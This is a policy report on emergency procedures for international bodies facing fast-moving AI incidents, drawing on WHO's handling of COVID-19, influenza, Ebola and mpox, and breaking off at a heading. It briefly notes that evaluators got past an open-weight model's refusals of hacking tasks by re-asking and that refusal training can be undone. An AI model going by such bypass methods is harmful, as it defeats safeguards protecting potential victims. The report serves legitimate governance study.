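# Emergency decision procedures for international bodies facing a fast-moving AI incident

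## What an emergency procedure does, and why a model release tests it

An emergency decision procedure lets an international body act faster than it ordinarily can. The member states agree in advance who may raise the alarm and on what evidence, what that official or committee may then do without first asking every government, and when the special powers end. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, has a standing procedure of this kind for disease outbreaks under a treaty, the International Health Regulations (IHR), and the European Union (EU) has several for health threats. No international body has one for artificial intelligence.

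Governments have more reason to want an emergency procedure than they did a year ago. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Companies and regulators have focused mostly on preventing such models from doing harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they have neglected planning a joint response for when prevention fails, and that some of the most important conversations would first take place during a crisis.

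This report distinguishes between incidents, emergencies and crises. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm through a fault, misuse or its operators' loss of control. An incident is an emergency when serious harm is likely to cross borders and grow faster than the governments concerned can make decisions by their ordinary methods. In a crisis, the harm has already outpaced the response, with hospitals, payments or power supplies failing, or governments threatening one another. For example, if criminals use a model to break into one company's network, that is an incident. It becomes an emergency if the same method works on software that most of Europe's hospitals run, even if no hospital has lost any records yet.

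### Why bodies of many states are slow

Many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no member objects. The diplomats at the meeting seldom have the authority to accept new wording. They send it home, where the foreign ministry consults the ministries for trade, defence and industry. Instructions come back days or weeks later, often with an amendment that every other delegation must then send home.

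*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a forum with broad membership may be very slow to agree and may settle for only what its least willing members accept. Small clubs such as the G7 can move sooner because their members already think alike. But a club that excludes China, which produces several of the strongest downloadable models, could do little about those models.

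An international body has no police and no access to a company's servers, so even after a quick decision it has to ask governments to act under their own laws. Governments are reluctant to give international bodies such powers of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model in proposals for an AI inspectorate, was founded in 1957. It adopted a safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons with the 1968 treaty, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. The same review collects 49 proposals for new AI institutions, including agencies that could inspect models, limit their deployment or halt their development. As of December 2026, no international AI body can order anyone to restrict a model. The European Commission can restrict one, but only on the EU market.

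States have a reason to agree in advance even when they distrust one another. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the players don't know where the threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate, because each doubts that the others will pay. A written rule about what everyone will do, and at what point, removes some of that doubt. But a state whose own company made the dangerous model would still have its own interests to protect, and it is the state most likely to object during an incident.

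### The six steps

Mengesha finds that nuclear safety, public health and critical infrastructure protection share three basic elements, which are a prior commitment to notify and coordinate, compatible procedures, and a standing forum for meeting. Dividing the work of emergency response more finely helps when comparing one emergency with another.

1. Notice. Whoever first learns of the danger has a duty to report it, to a known address and within a fixed time.
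2. Verification. The body, or experts it trusts, check whether the report is true and how bad the danger is. They need the right to ask for evidence, and sources other than the state or company concerned.
3. Declaration. An official or committee, whom the rules name, formally states that an emergency exists. The condition that starts the emergency procedure is the trigger.
4. Authority to act. Someone orders or recommends measures at once. Where member states have given an official or a small group this power beforehand, it is delegated authority.
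5. Information sharing. The body passes what it knows to the people who must respond, and decides what to hold back from the public and for how long.
6. Ending. The measures stop. Under an expiry clause they end on a set date unless the members renew them, so nobody has to win a vote to get the ordinary rules back.

The steps overlap in practice, and information has to flow from the first hour. Several steps are harder in an AI incident than in a disease outbreak or reactor accident. A company will usually know of a dangerous fault before any government does, and it has commercial reasons to delay reporting it. Experts cannot verify much without access to the model, yet *International AI Institutions* records the concern that an international project with such access might leak the model.

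Deciding when to declare an AI emergency is difficult partly because, as Mengesha points out, AI harms often lack clear boundaries. An attack on computers can turn into a biosafety problem if it disables a laboratory's protections. For nuclear events, the IAEA supplies a common vocabulary for severity, so officials need not argue over terms during an accident. A trigger that is met too easily causes false alarms, which damage the body's credibility and bring pressure to relax the standard, while a trigger that is too strict lets harm build up unseen.

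*International AI Institutions* raises a more basic doubt about emergency procedures, warning that an international response to an AI system already in use might be "far too slow" to help. How true this is depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the working model.

### What governments can still do after a release

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users send it requests and receive answers but never hold the weights, so the provider can cut off access, limit it to chosen users, or withdraw the model. The provider can also watch for abuse, ban accounts, and tighten its filters as it learns of new ways to get around them.

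The events of June 2026 show the speed involved. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had introduced three days earlier. Anthropic said it received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Willison (2026), a software developer, had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored global access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after working with the government.

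So a government can stop a hosted model within an afternoon if it has legal power over the company. Here, one state made that decision for users everywhere. The order gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic said the only evidence it had received was verbal and concerned a weakness that let users get the model to find minor software flaws other public models could also find. An international body in the same position would have had the authority to act but little verification of the concern.

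Less drastic measures include asking a developer to delay a release and limiting who first gets access to a model. The US government asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and OpenAI later released them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai at first gave its model GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

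An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, copy and run. According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up monitoring, control over users, and the ability to improve safeguards later or withdraw the model. Users can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

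The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shows how fast copies of a model multiply. Florent Daudens, who posts as fdaudens on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, counted 540,000 downloads of the eight original versions in the first seven days. In the same week, other people published more than 550 derived models, which drew 2.5 million downloads. Daudens later counted over 800 derived models by 2 February, with more than 6 million downloads against 2 million for the originals. Downloads overstate the number of holders, since one machine may fetch a file many times. Still, an order to take down DeepSeek's own pages at the end of the first week would have missed the derived models, which accounted for most of the downloads. Other models have also drawn many downloads. The *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), which covers mid-June to mid-July 2026, lists 1.14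 million for a coding model and 1.79 million for a compressed copy of a model named Ornith.

Microsoft has twice tried to withdraw a model after releasing it. In 2024 its researchers deleted WizardLM 2 a few hours after publishing it, because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it elsewhere. The second model was VibeVoice, a speech generator. The change log of a community copy, *VibeVoice* (2025), records that the larger model's weights were released on 26 August 2025 and backed up on 4 September, after Microsoft had removed its own pages. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page still carries a notice from 5 September explaining that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

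Removing the main copies still deters casual users and slows the development of new versions. Governments can also warn the likely targets, get software makers to patch the weaknesses that the model can exploit, and watch for signs of misuse. They can ban companies from using the model, and SiliconANGLE mentions reports that the US administration was considering this for Chinese open models. Such a ban would not stop attackers, because it only restricts firms that obey the law.

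Software makers often publish a fix in their source code before the update reaches users, and a capable model can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A body that shares a warning too widely or too early may therefore help attackers.

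A model's large size helps defenders for a while. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression, which is too large for an ordinary home computer (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Anyone who wants to run it needs servers, and the companies that rent out servers can look for abuse, but they cannot see into machines that an attacker owns.

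Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself during a 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In the same article, a critic, Papadatos, answers that attackers can change tactics in a week and hospitals cannot. Both points matter for an emergency order, because a takedown that attackers can evade may still deprive a hospital's security staff of a tool.

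There is less experience with theft than with the other cases. Stolen weights resemble openly released ones in that the company cannot disable them by shutting down its own service, but fewer people hold them. While the thieves keep the weights to themselves, police and intelligence services may be able to find and seize them. Hosting sites can also prepare to block an upload, though a slightly altered file will get past a filter that looks for exact copies. These measures all depend on the company noticing the theft and reporting it promptly, despite some harm to its reputation. Once the thieves publish the weights, governments can only rely on warnings, patches and surveillance.

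For a planned open-weight release, the best time to act is before the weights are uploaded. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it completed safety work. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in late October 2026, promised the weights, and published them about twelve days later. Those twelve days were the only time outsiders could test the model while Moonshot could still withhold the weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had cut hacking material from the model's data as a precaution.

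### How long the warning lasts

A dangerous ability usually appears first in a hosted model and some months later in an open-weight one, and defenders can use the interval to prepare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this interval using a combined index of benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

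For emergency planning, an open-weight model's lag behind equally capable hosted models is more useful when measured on the day its weights are released, because a running count keeps rising until a better open-weight model appears. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag on release day was 64 days. Several earlier flagship open-weight models came out two to six months after their hosted equals, and Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

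The lag has been longer in hacking. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in October. On 8 December, AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as a hosted model from June 2026, so the ability had taken about five months to become downloadable, despite Moonshot's cut to the training data.

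The choice of test affects all these numbers. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A body that wants its warnings and patches ready in time would do better to plan on the shortest estimates, about two months for general ability and four for hacking, though a theft of weights could cut either lag to zero.

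## How WHO learned of COVID-19 and raised the alarm, December 2019 to March 2020

When COVID-19 appeared, WHO already had written rules for raising an alarm. Governments had agreed to them in 2005, two years after severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), also a coronavirus disease, infected 8,096 people and killed 774. The rules set reporting deadlines for states and gave only one official, WHO's Director-General, the power to declare an emergency. He declared an emergency 30 days after WHO first heard of the outbreak, but many governments did little until March.

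### What the rules required

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) requires every state to keep a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Local health workers who see more illness or death than expected must report it at once, and national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. If they find that the event may be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), they must notify WHO within 24 hours. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

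A government that keeps to these limits notifies WHO within three days after national officials receive the report. But the 24 hours start only when officials finish their assessment, and outsiders can rarely tell when the assessment began. The 2024 amendments to the regulations kept the 24-hour limit, as the text published by the Council of the European Union shows.

Officials make the assessment with a decision instrument in Annex 2 of the regulations. They answer four questions: whether the event's effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. States must always report smallpox, polio, SARS and new subtypes of influenza, without going through the questions. A new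 virus is not on that list, so officials have to answer the questions when they know least about it.

WHO can act without waiting for a notification. Article 9 lets it use reports from other sources, such as newspapers or other governments, but it must ask the state concerned to verify them before acting on them. Under Article 10, that state has 24 hours to reply and to hand over the public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the state declines, WHO may tell other governments what it knows when the risk is large enough, but it cannot send its own investigators without the state's consent. According to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report on progress* (2021), a growing majority of outbreak alerts reach WHO through news or social media. WHO's member states had called for the review in May 2020, and it was led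 by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, former heads of government of Liberia and New Zealand.

Article 11 restricts what WHO can share. When a state notifies or consults WHO, WHO normally keeps the details from other governments until the Director-General declares a PHEIC or WHO confirms that the disease has spread abroad. It can also release them if local control is likely to fail or if immediate border measures are needed. In each case it must consult the state first. It can inform the public only if news of the event is already out and people need an authoritative account. This rule encourages governments to report early, because they can do so without immediately alarming their trading partners, but it also means those partners learn of the event later.

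The Director-General makes the declaration under Article 12, after consulting the state where the event is happening. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the procedure continues without that state's consent. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who picks them mainly from a standing roster. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected state. That state may present its case to the committee, but it cannot have the meeting postponed to do so. The Director-General alone makes the final decision.

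A declaration gives WHO no power to order anything. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations under Article 15, for example on quarantine or border screening, but states are free to ignore them. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They cannot continue past the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of WHO's member states) after the declaration. The PHEIC itself has no expiry date, so the Director-General has to end it by the same procedure used to declare it.

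### How the warning reached WHO

On 27 December 2019 a hospital in Wuhan reported several cases of unexplained pneumonia to a district disease control centre. This date comes from a Chinese government white paper summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*. Three days later the city's health commission sent two urgent notices to hospitals. Doctors had meanwhile sent samples to commercial laboratories, which sequenced them and found signs of a new coronavirus resembling SARS.

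The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) established from interviews and internal correspondence that WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December. That morning, a Chinese business publication reported on one of the notices. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the coverage and emailed WHO for more information. ProMED, an online service for outbreak reports, posted a machine translation of the article, which WHO's monitoring system picked up. In the afternoon, Wuhan's health commission published a bulletin about 27 cases, which WHO's office in China noticed online. None of these was a notification from China's national focal point.

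WHO later changed its account of that day. In its first timeline, published in April 2020, it wrote that the Wuhan commission had reported the cluster (WHO, 2020). In the June replacement, it explained that its own staff had picked up a statement from the commission's website (WHO, 2020). The correction matters in the argument over whether China met its duty to notify, because a bulletin on a city website does not count as a notification.

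WHO's regional office formally asked China for information on 1 January, and WHO's representative there repeated the request the next day. On 3 January the regional office asked for verification under Article 10, and Chinese officials briefed WHO on 44 cases the same day. China therefore met the 24-hour deadline if it is counted from the Article 10 request, but not if it is counted from the first request two days earlier.

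On 5 January WHO alerted every government through a restricted website and published its first notice for the public. The Wuhan bulletin had already made the outbreak public, so confidentiality was less of an obstacle than it would have been after a private notification.

Laboratories abroad needed the virus's genetic sequence to develop a specific test. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had almost the entire sequence by 2 January. A Shanghai laboratory submitted a complete sequence to GenBank, an open database, on 5 January, but it became public only on 11 January. An outbreak notice from that month, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), gives 12 January as the date China shared the sequence. WHO issued a partner laboratory's testing protocol on 13 January, just two days after the sequence became public, so an earlier release would probably have brought tests forward by several days.

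Also on 13 January, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a woman who had travelled from Wuhan five days earlier. Japan reported the second on 15 January. It was still unclear whether the virus was spreading between people. On 14 January WHO told reporters that limited human-to-human transmission was possible, and tweeted the same day that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of it. China agreed on 15 January to let WHO staff visit Wuhan, and they arrived on 20 January. That day, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that people were passing on the virus and that health workers had caught it.

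### The divided committee

The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, convened an Emergency Committee of 15 experts on 22 January. They reached no conclusion that day, and on 23 January they split evenly on whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Several members thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no decision, but the regulations offer no lower level of warning. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January. By then, officials had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths.

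Tedros could have declared a PHEIC without the committee's support, as he did for mpox in 2022, but he accepted its advice. He flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January, and reconvened the committee on 30 January. This time it advised him that the outbreak met the criteria for a PHEIC, and he declared one that day. There were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, including eight cases of human-to-human transmission in four countries.

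The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. It acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but the definition supports its view, since it requires only a risk to other states and a possible need for a coordinated response. By 22 January, Thailand, Japan and the United States had confirmed cases, and Chinese experts had confirmed transmission between people. The committee members who wanted more information were asking for more certainty than the regulations required.

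The Panel's second criticism concerned WHO's advice in the weeks before the committee met. WHO had warned that transmission between people was possible and had advised health workers to protect themselves, but it based this advice on the balance of evidence. The Panel thought WHO could have told governments to assume that the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise. Such a default would sometimes cause false alarms, and the Panel suggested it only for new pathogens that infect the airways, since these spread faster than investigators can work. A similar default might suit the release of a dangerous open-weight model, because copies could also spread faster than investigators can work.

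### The lost month

The longest delay came after the declaration. Some of the intervals below overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total delay, and WHO and China could not have avoided all of it.

| Interval | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital report to WHO hearing of the outbreak | 27 to 31 December | 4 |
| WHO's first request to China's reply | 1 to 3 January | 2 |
| WHO hearing of the outbreak to its alert to all governments | 31 December to 5 January | 5 |
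| Nearly complete genome to public release of a sequence | 2 to 11 January | 9 |
| WHO hearing of the outbreak to its first visit to Wuhan | 31 December to 20 January | 20 |
| First confirmed case abroad to first committee meeting | 13 to 22 January | 9 |
| First committee meeting to PHEIC | 22 to 30 January | 8 |
| PHEIC to WHO calling the outbreak a pandemic | 30 January to 11 March | 41 |

When the committee recommended a PHEIC, it said countries could still stop the virus if they found cases early, isolated and treated them, traced their contacts and kept people apart. On 4 February, with only 176 cases outside China, Tedros told WHO's Executive Board that there was "a window of opportunity", but few governments used it. By 11 March, when WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases.

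The Independent Panel called February "a lost month" and gave two reasons for governments' inaction: most did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting while the danger remained uncertain. Many also failed to understand that a PHEIC was WHO's highest level of alert. WHO faced growing demands to use the word "pandemic", although the regulations at that time neither used nor defined it. Governments acted more forcefully after WHO used the word on 11 March, but it is hard to know how much it contributed, because by then many of them had local outbreaks and filling hospitals.

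Countries that reacted early had often prepared their own procedures. The Panel examined 28 national responses and found that experience of SARS had led governments in East and South-East Asia to set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. Official preparedness scores, however, did not predict how well countries coped, and the United States ranked highest on one of the main indexes. An alarm from an international body is therefore likely to achieve little unless governments have already decided on and rehearsed their response.

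### China's and WHO's defence

China's government maintains that it shared what it knew. *Timeline of China releasing information on COVID-19 and advancing international cooperation int'l* (2020), published by the state news agency Xinhua, dates China's regular reports to WHO and the United States from 3 January. The heads of the Chinese and American disease control agencies spoke by phone the next day. China told WHO on 9 January that it had provisionally identified a new coronavirus, and on 10 January it supplied primers and probes, the short pieces of genetic material that laboratories need to test for the virus.

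These dates mostly match the Panel's chronology, and the disagreement is largely about what China left out or delayed. Xinhua's entry for 2 January mentions only that two national institutes received samples and began to identify the pathogen. The Panel found that the Wuhan institute had nearly the whole genome that day, and that WHO had to wait until 16 January for a more complete list of cases. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, written for the US Congress, also discusses attempts by Chinese authorities to discipline people who spoke publicly about the epidemic. The Panel praised the Wuhan doctors who raised the alarm, but its interim report, quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*, found that local and national authorities could have applied public health measures "more forcefully" in January.

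WHO requested information on 1 and 2 January, issued a worldwide alert on 5 January, and published guidance for governments between 10 and 12 January. The Panel said that WHO had spread the first alert quickly, and put much of the blame on the regulations, which it said "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". News and scientific data spread almost instantly, while officials worked through confidentiality rules and requests for verification. The Panel recommended that WHO have the authority to publish information and send expert missions immediately.

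One argument against this recommendation is that a government that expects WHO to publish its report may delay reporting or describe the event more vaguely. This matters less if the government could not have kept the event quiet anyway, as in Wuhan, where journalists and online monitors had the story within a day of the first notice to hospitals. A fault inside an AI company's unreleased model would not be publicly visible in this way, so a body that published every report at once might receive fewer of them.

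### Why governments hesitate to report

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* points out that prompt reporting depends on a state's willingness to report as well as its ability to detect an outbreak. The state that reports suffers losses almost immediately, while much of the benefit goes to others. A 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) in South Korea involved only 185 cases but cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism, by the Panel's figures. Under the decision instrument, a likely travel or trade ban is one of the reasons to notify, so a government may be most obliged to report when it has most to lose.

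South Africa's experience with the Omicron variant showed that reporting a threat early can harm the country that reports it. Its scientists detected the variant quickly, and the country reported it to WHO on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain and EU governments were suspending travel from southern Africa, and on 29 November the United States barred most foreign travellers from eight countries in the region. WHO had cautioned against such bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch officials later found Omicron in a sample taken on 19 November, so the variant was already in the Netherlands five days before South Africa became the first country to report it.

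The regulations do little to prevent this. Article 43 lets states go beyond WHO's advice if their measures rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than reasonable alternatives would. A government that turns travellers away must inform WHO within 48 hours, give its reasons, and review the measure within three months. WHO may ask it to reconsider, and the country affected may ask for talks, but the regulations provide for no penalty or compensation. When Tedros declared the COVID-19 emergency, the committee did not recommend any travel restrictions. By 23 March 2020, 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed them, according to International Organization for Migration figures in *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Scholars disagree about whether these restrictions broke the regulations or were a necessary precaution.

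An AI company would have a similar reason to stay silent. The US order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's newest models within hours, and a company that expects such an order if it reports a fault will be tempted to fix the fault quietly before reporting it.

### What the Pandemic Agreement offers in return

Governments tried to improve the bargain with the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 and which WHO describes as legally binding. Article 12 provides for a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, they would get a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from these samples and sequences. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of its output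 as it is produced, including at least 10 per cent of output as a donation.

Negotiators have not finished the annex that will contain the details. States cannot sign the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the Agreement before it takes effect. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival plans that governments discussed in July. The African countries want the states that provide samples to keep control of the samples and raw data, with access through a network of national and regional institutions. The EU would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules. Both plans include binding contracts and permanent identifiers, so that officials can trace a sample and any sequence made from it.

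The hardest dispute is over when a user's obligations begin. In December 2025, more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the moment they gain access. These states fear that voluntary promises would fail them, and the COVID-19 vaccine rollout supports that fear. By spring 2021 several rich countries had secured enough doses for twice their populations, while the Panel found that fewer than one per cent of people in the poorest countries had received a dose. The EU and other industrialised countries reply that full obligations at the research stage would slow science, burden small companies and drive researchers to get samples elsewhere.

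Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that access to pathogens gives countries much leverage, because a manufacturer can often get the same virus elsewhere. He also argues that conditions on access would hinder the scientific cooperation needed to develop vaccines quickly. He would instead attach the obligations to the approval and sale of finished products, where governments have reliable power over manufacturers. This would avoid having to prove which sample a company had used, but the governments that control the largest markets would have to be willing to enforce obligations that mainly benefit other countries.

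*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that negotiators met again in September without reaching consensus, although delegates saw their positions moving closer. After another round in November, governments restated their aim of finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026). The benefits under discussion include money, medical products, research partnerships and help building laboratories. They would reward a country for sharing a virus but would not compensate it for the flights and trade it might lose by reporting an outbreak first.

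## Who declares an emergency when experts are accused, late or divided: influenza 2009, Ebola 2014, mpox 2022 and 2024

Before COVID-19, WHO was accused of declaring one emergency too readily and another too late. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, critics accused its expert advisers of serving drug companies. In 2014 the Director-General consulted an Emergency Committee only after Ebola had killed more than 900 people. When the committee on mpox split in 2022, the Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), WHO's formal alarm, against the view of most members. In May 2026 he declared a PHEIC before a committee had met.

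| Outbreak | First report to WHO | First committee meeting | PHEIC declared | Committee's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | 18 April | 25 April | 25 April | In favour |
| Ebola, 2014 | 23 March | 6 August | 8 August | In favour |
| Mpox, 2022 | 7 May | 23 June | 23 July | Nine against, six in favour |
| Mpox, 2024 | No single date | 14 August | 14 August | In favour |
| Ebola, 2026 | 5 May | 19 May | 17 May | In favour, after the declaration |

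In 2014 the committee took two days to give its advice, but 136 days had passed before it met. Only the Director-General can convene it.

### Influenza 2009: a fast alarm and a secret committee

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared an emergency one week after the United States notified WHO of a new H1N1 influenza virus. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the later review, said in a briefing excerpted in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO* (2010) that this was the first PHEIC under the 2005 regulations. On 11 June 2009 Chan declared a pandemic by moving to phase 6, the top of a separate influenza scale. This committed several European governments to large vaccine purchases, because their standing contracts with manufacturers took effect once WHO announced a pandemic. Most people who caught the virus recovered easily, and governments were left with millions of doses they did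 not need.

Critics made two main charges against WHO. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports the first, that WHO had rewritten its guidelines in April 2009 to remove references to the severity of a pandemic, which WHO denied. The People's Health Movement's *13.02 Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* describes the second, that lobbying by vaccine manufacturers had caused WHO to overreact. WHO could not easily answer the second charge because, to protect committee members from outside pressure, it had kept all their names except the chair's secret until the pandemic was over. In June 2010 the BMJ, a medical journal, reported that makers of influenza drugs had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance.

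Fineberg's committee cleared WHO of malfeasance in its preliminary report, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review Of WHO Performance On H1N1 Pandemic* (2011). The final version, WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011), kept that finding but criticised WHO for concealing the advisers' names and for describing pandemics inconsistently. Some of WHO's public material implied that a pandemic had to be severe, but the formal definition did not.

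The reviewers found no sign that money had influenced the decision, but secrecy had still damaged trust in it. An AI body would have more trouble finding advisers without a financial interest, because many people who can judge an advanced model work for its developer or a competitor. It could at least publish its advisers' names and interests when it appoints them.

### Ebola 2014: warnings without a declaration

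WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. A week later the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called its spread unprecedented, and in June it said the epidemic was out of control. Chan declared a PHEIC on 8 August, when the affected countries had reported more than 1,700 cases. The epidemic had killed over 11,000 people by May 2015, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015).

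The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), six outside experts chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. The panel wrote in its interim report that it still could not tell why warnings between May and July had not led to an adequate response. Its final report gave several reasons, according to a summary in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. WHO had ignored warnings from its own staff and from MSF, and had not challenged governments that failed to act. Its staff were not used to running a large emergency in several countries, and the organisation was still sensitive to the criticism of 2009.

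If that last reason is right, the dispute over influenza made WHO slower to act against a far deadlier disease. Its effect is hard to separate from the other causes, because WHO also had reason to delay when the affected governments feared for their trade and flights. The Panel found that many states did impose travel restrictions beyond WHO's advice after WHO raised the alarm.

The Panel proposed a lower level of alert that WHO could use before a full PHEIC. WHO promised to put the idea to a review committee in August 2015 (WHO 2015), but governments never added one to the regulations. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) argued against another idea under discussion, sanctions on states that impose unjustified travel bans, because the regulations are a political bargain. Governments had broken the travel rules after WHO and the affected countries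 failed to carry out their own duties, and were unlikely to vote for penalties against themselves.

The United Nations created a special Ebola mission to make up for lost time. Stocking judged the mission a poor solution because it is hard to build a new organisation during an emergency, CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws* reported. CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

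### Sending staff and money before the alarm

WHO's member states concluded from Ebola that WHO should be able to start work without a PHEIC. In 2016 they approved the Health Emergencies Programme, which put emergency staff at headquarters, in the regions and in countries under one budget and one chain of command. Its executive director reports to the Director-General.

The programme follows an internal manual, the Emergency Response Framework. Staff first assess the risk of an event and then grade it by how much help it needs from WHO. Grade 1 calls for a limited response, grade 2 for a moderate one and grade 3 for a major one that draws on the whole organisation. Under the 2017 edition, managers should grade a high-risk event within 24 hours of the assessment and set up an incident management team within another 24. Under the framework's "no regrets" policy, managers send enough people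 and money at the start, and nobody is to blame if less would have been enough.

A grade is a decision about WHO's own staff and money, so WHO can assign one without consulting an Emergency Committee, and it carries less diplomatic weight than a PHEIC. For COVID-19, WHO set up its incident management team on 1 January 2020, 29 days before it declared a PHEIC. Grading therefore serves part of the purpose that the Stocking panel intended for a lower alert. It is less effective at warning other governments, which may not notice an internal grade or know how to respond.

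WHO pays for the first teams and supplies from the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which governments created in 2015 with a target of US$100 million. Fineberg's committee had recommended a fund of that size four years earlier. The fund can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours. On 8 May 2018, the day the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an Ebola outbreak, WHO released $1 million from it. When Ebola returned in 2026, Tedros, Chan's successor, approved a further $3.4 million, bringing the total to $3.9 million by 20 May, according to WHO (2026). The fund cannot sustain a long response and relies on donors to refill it.

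### Mpox 2022: nine against, six in favour

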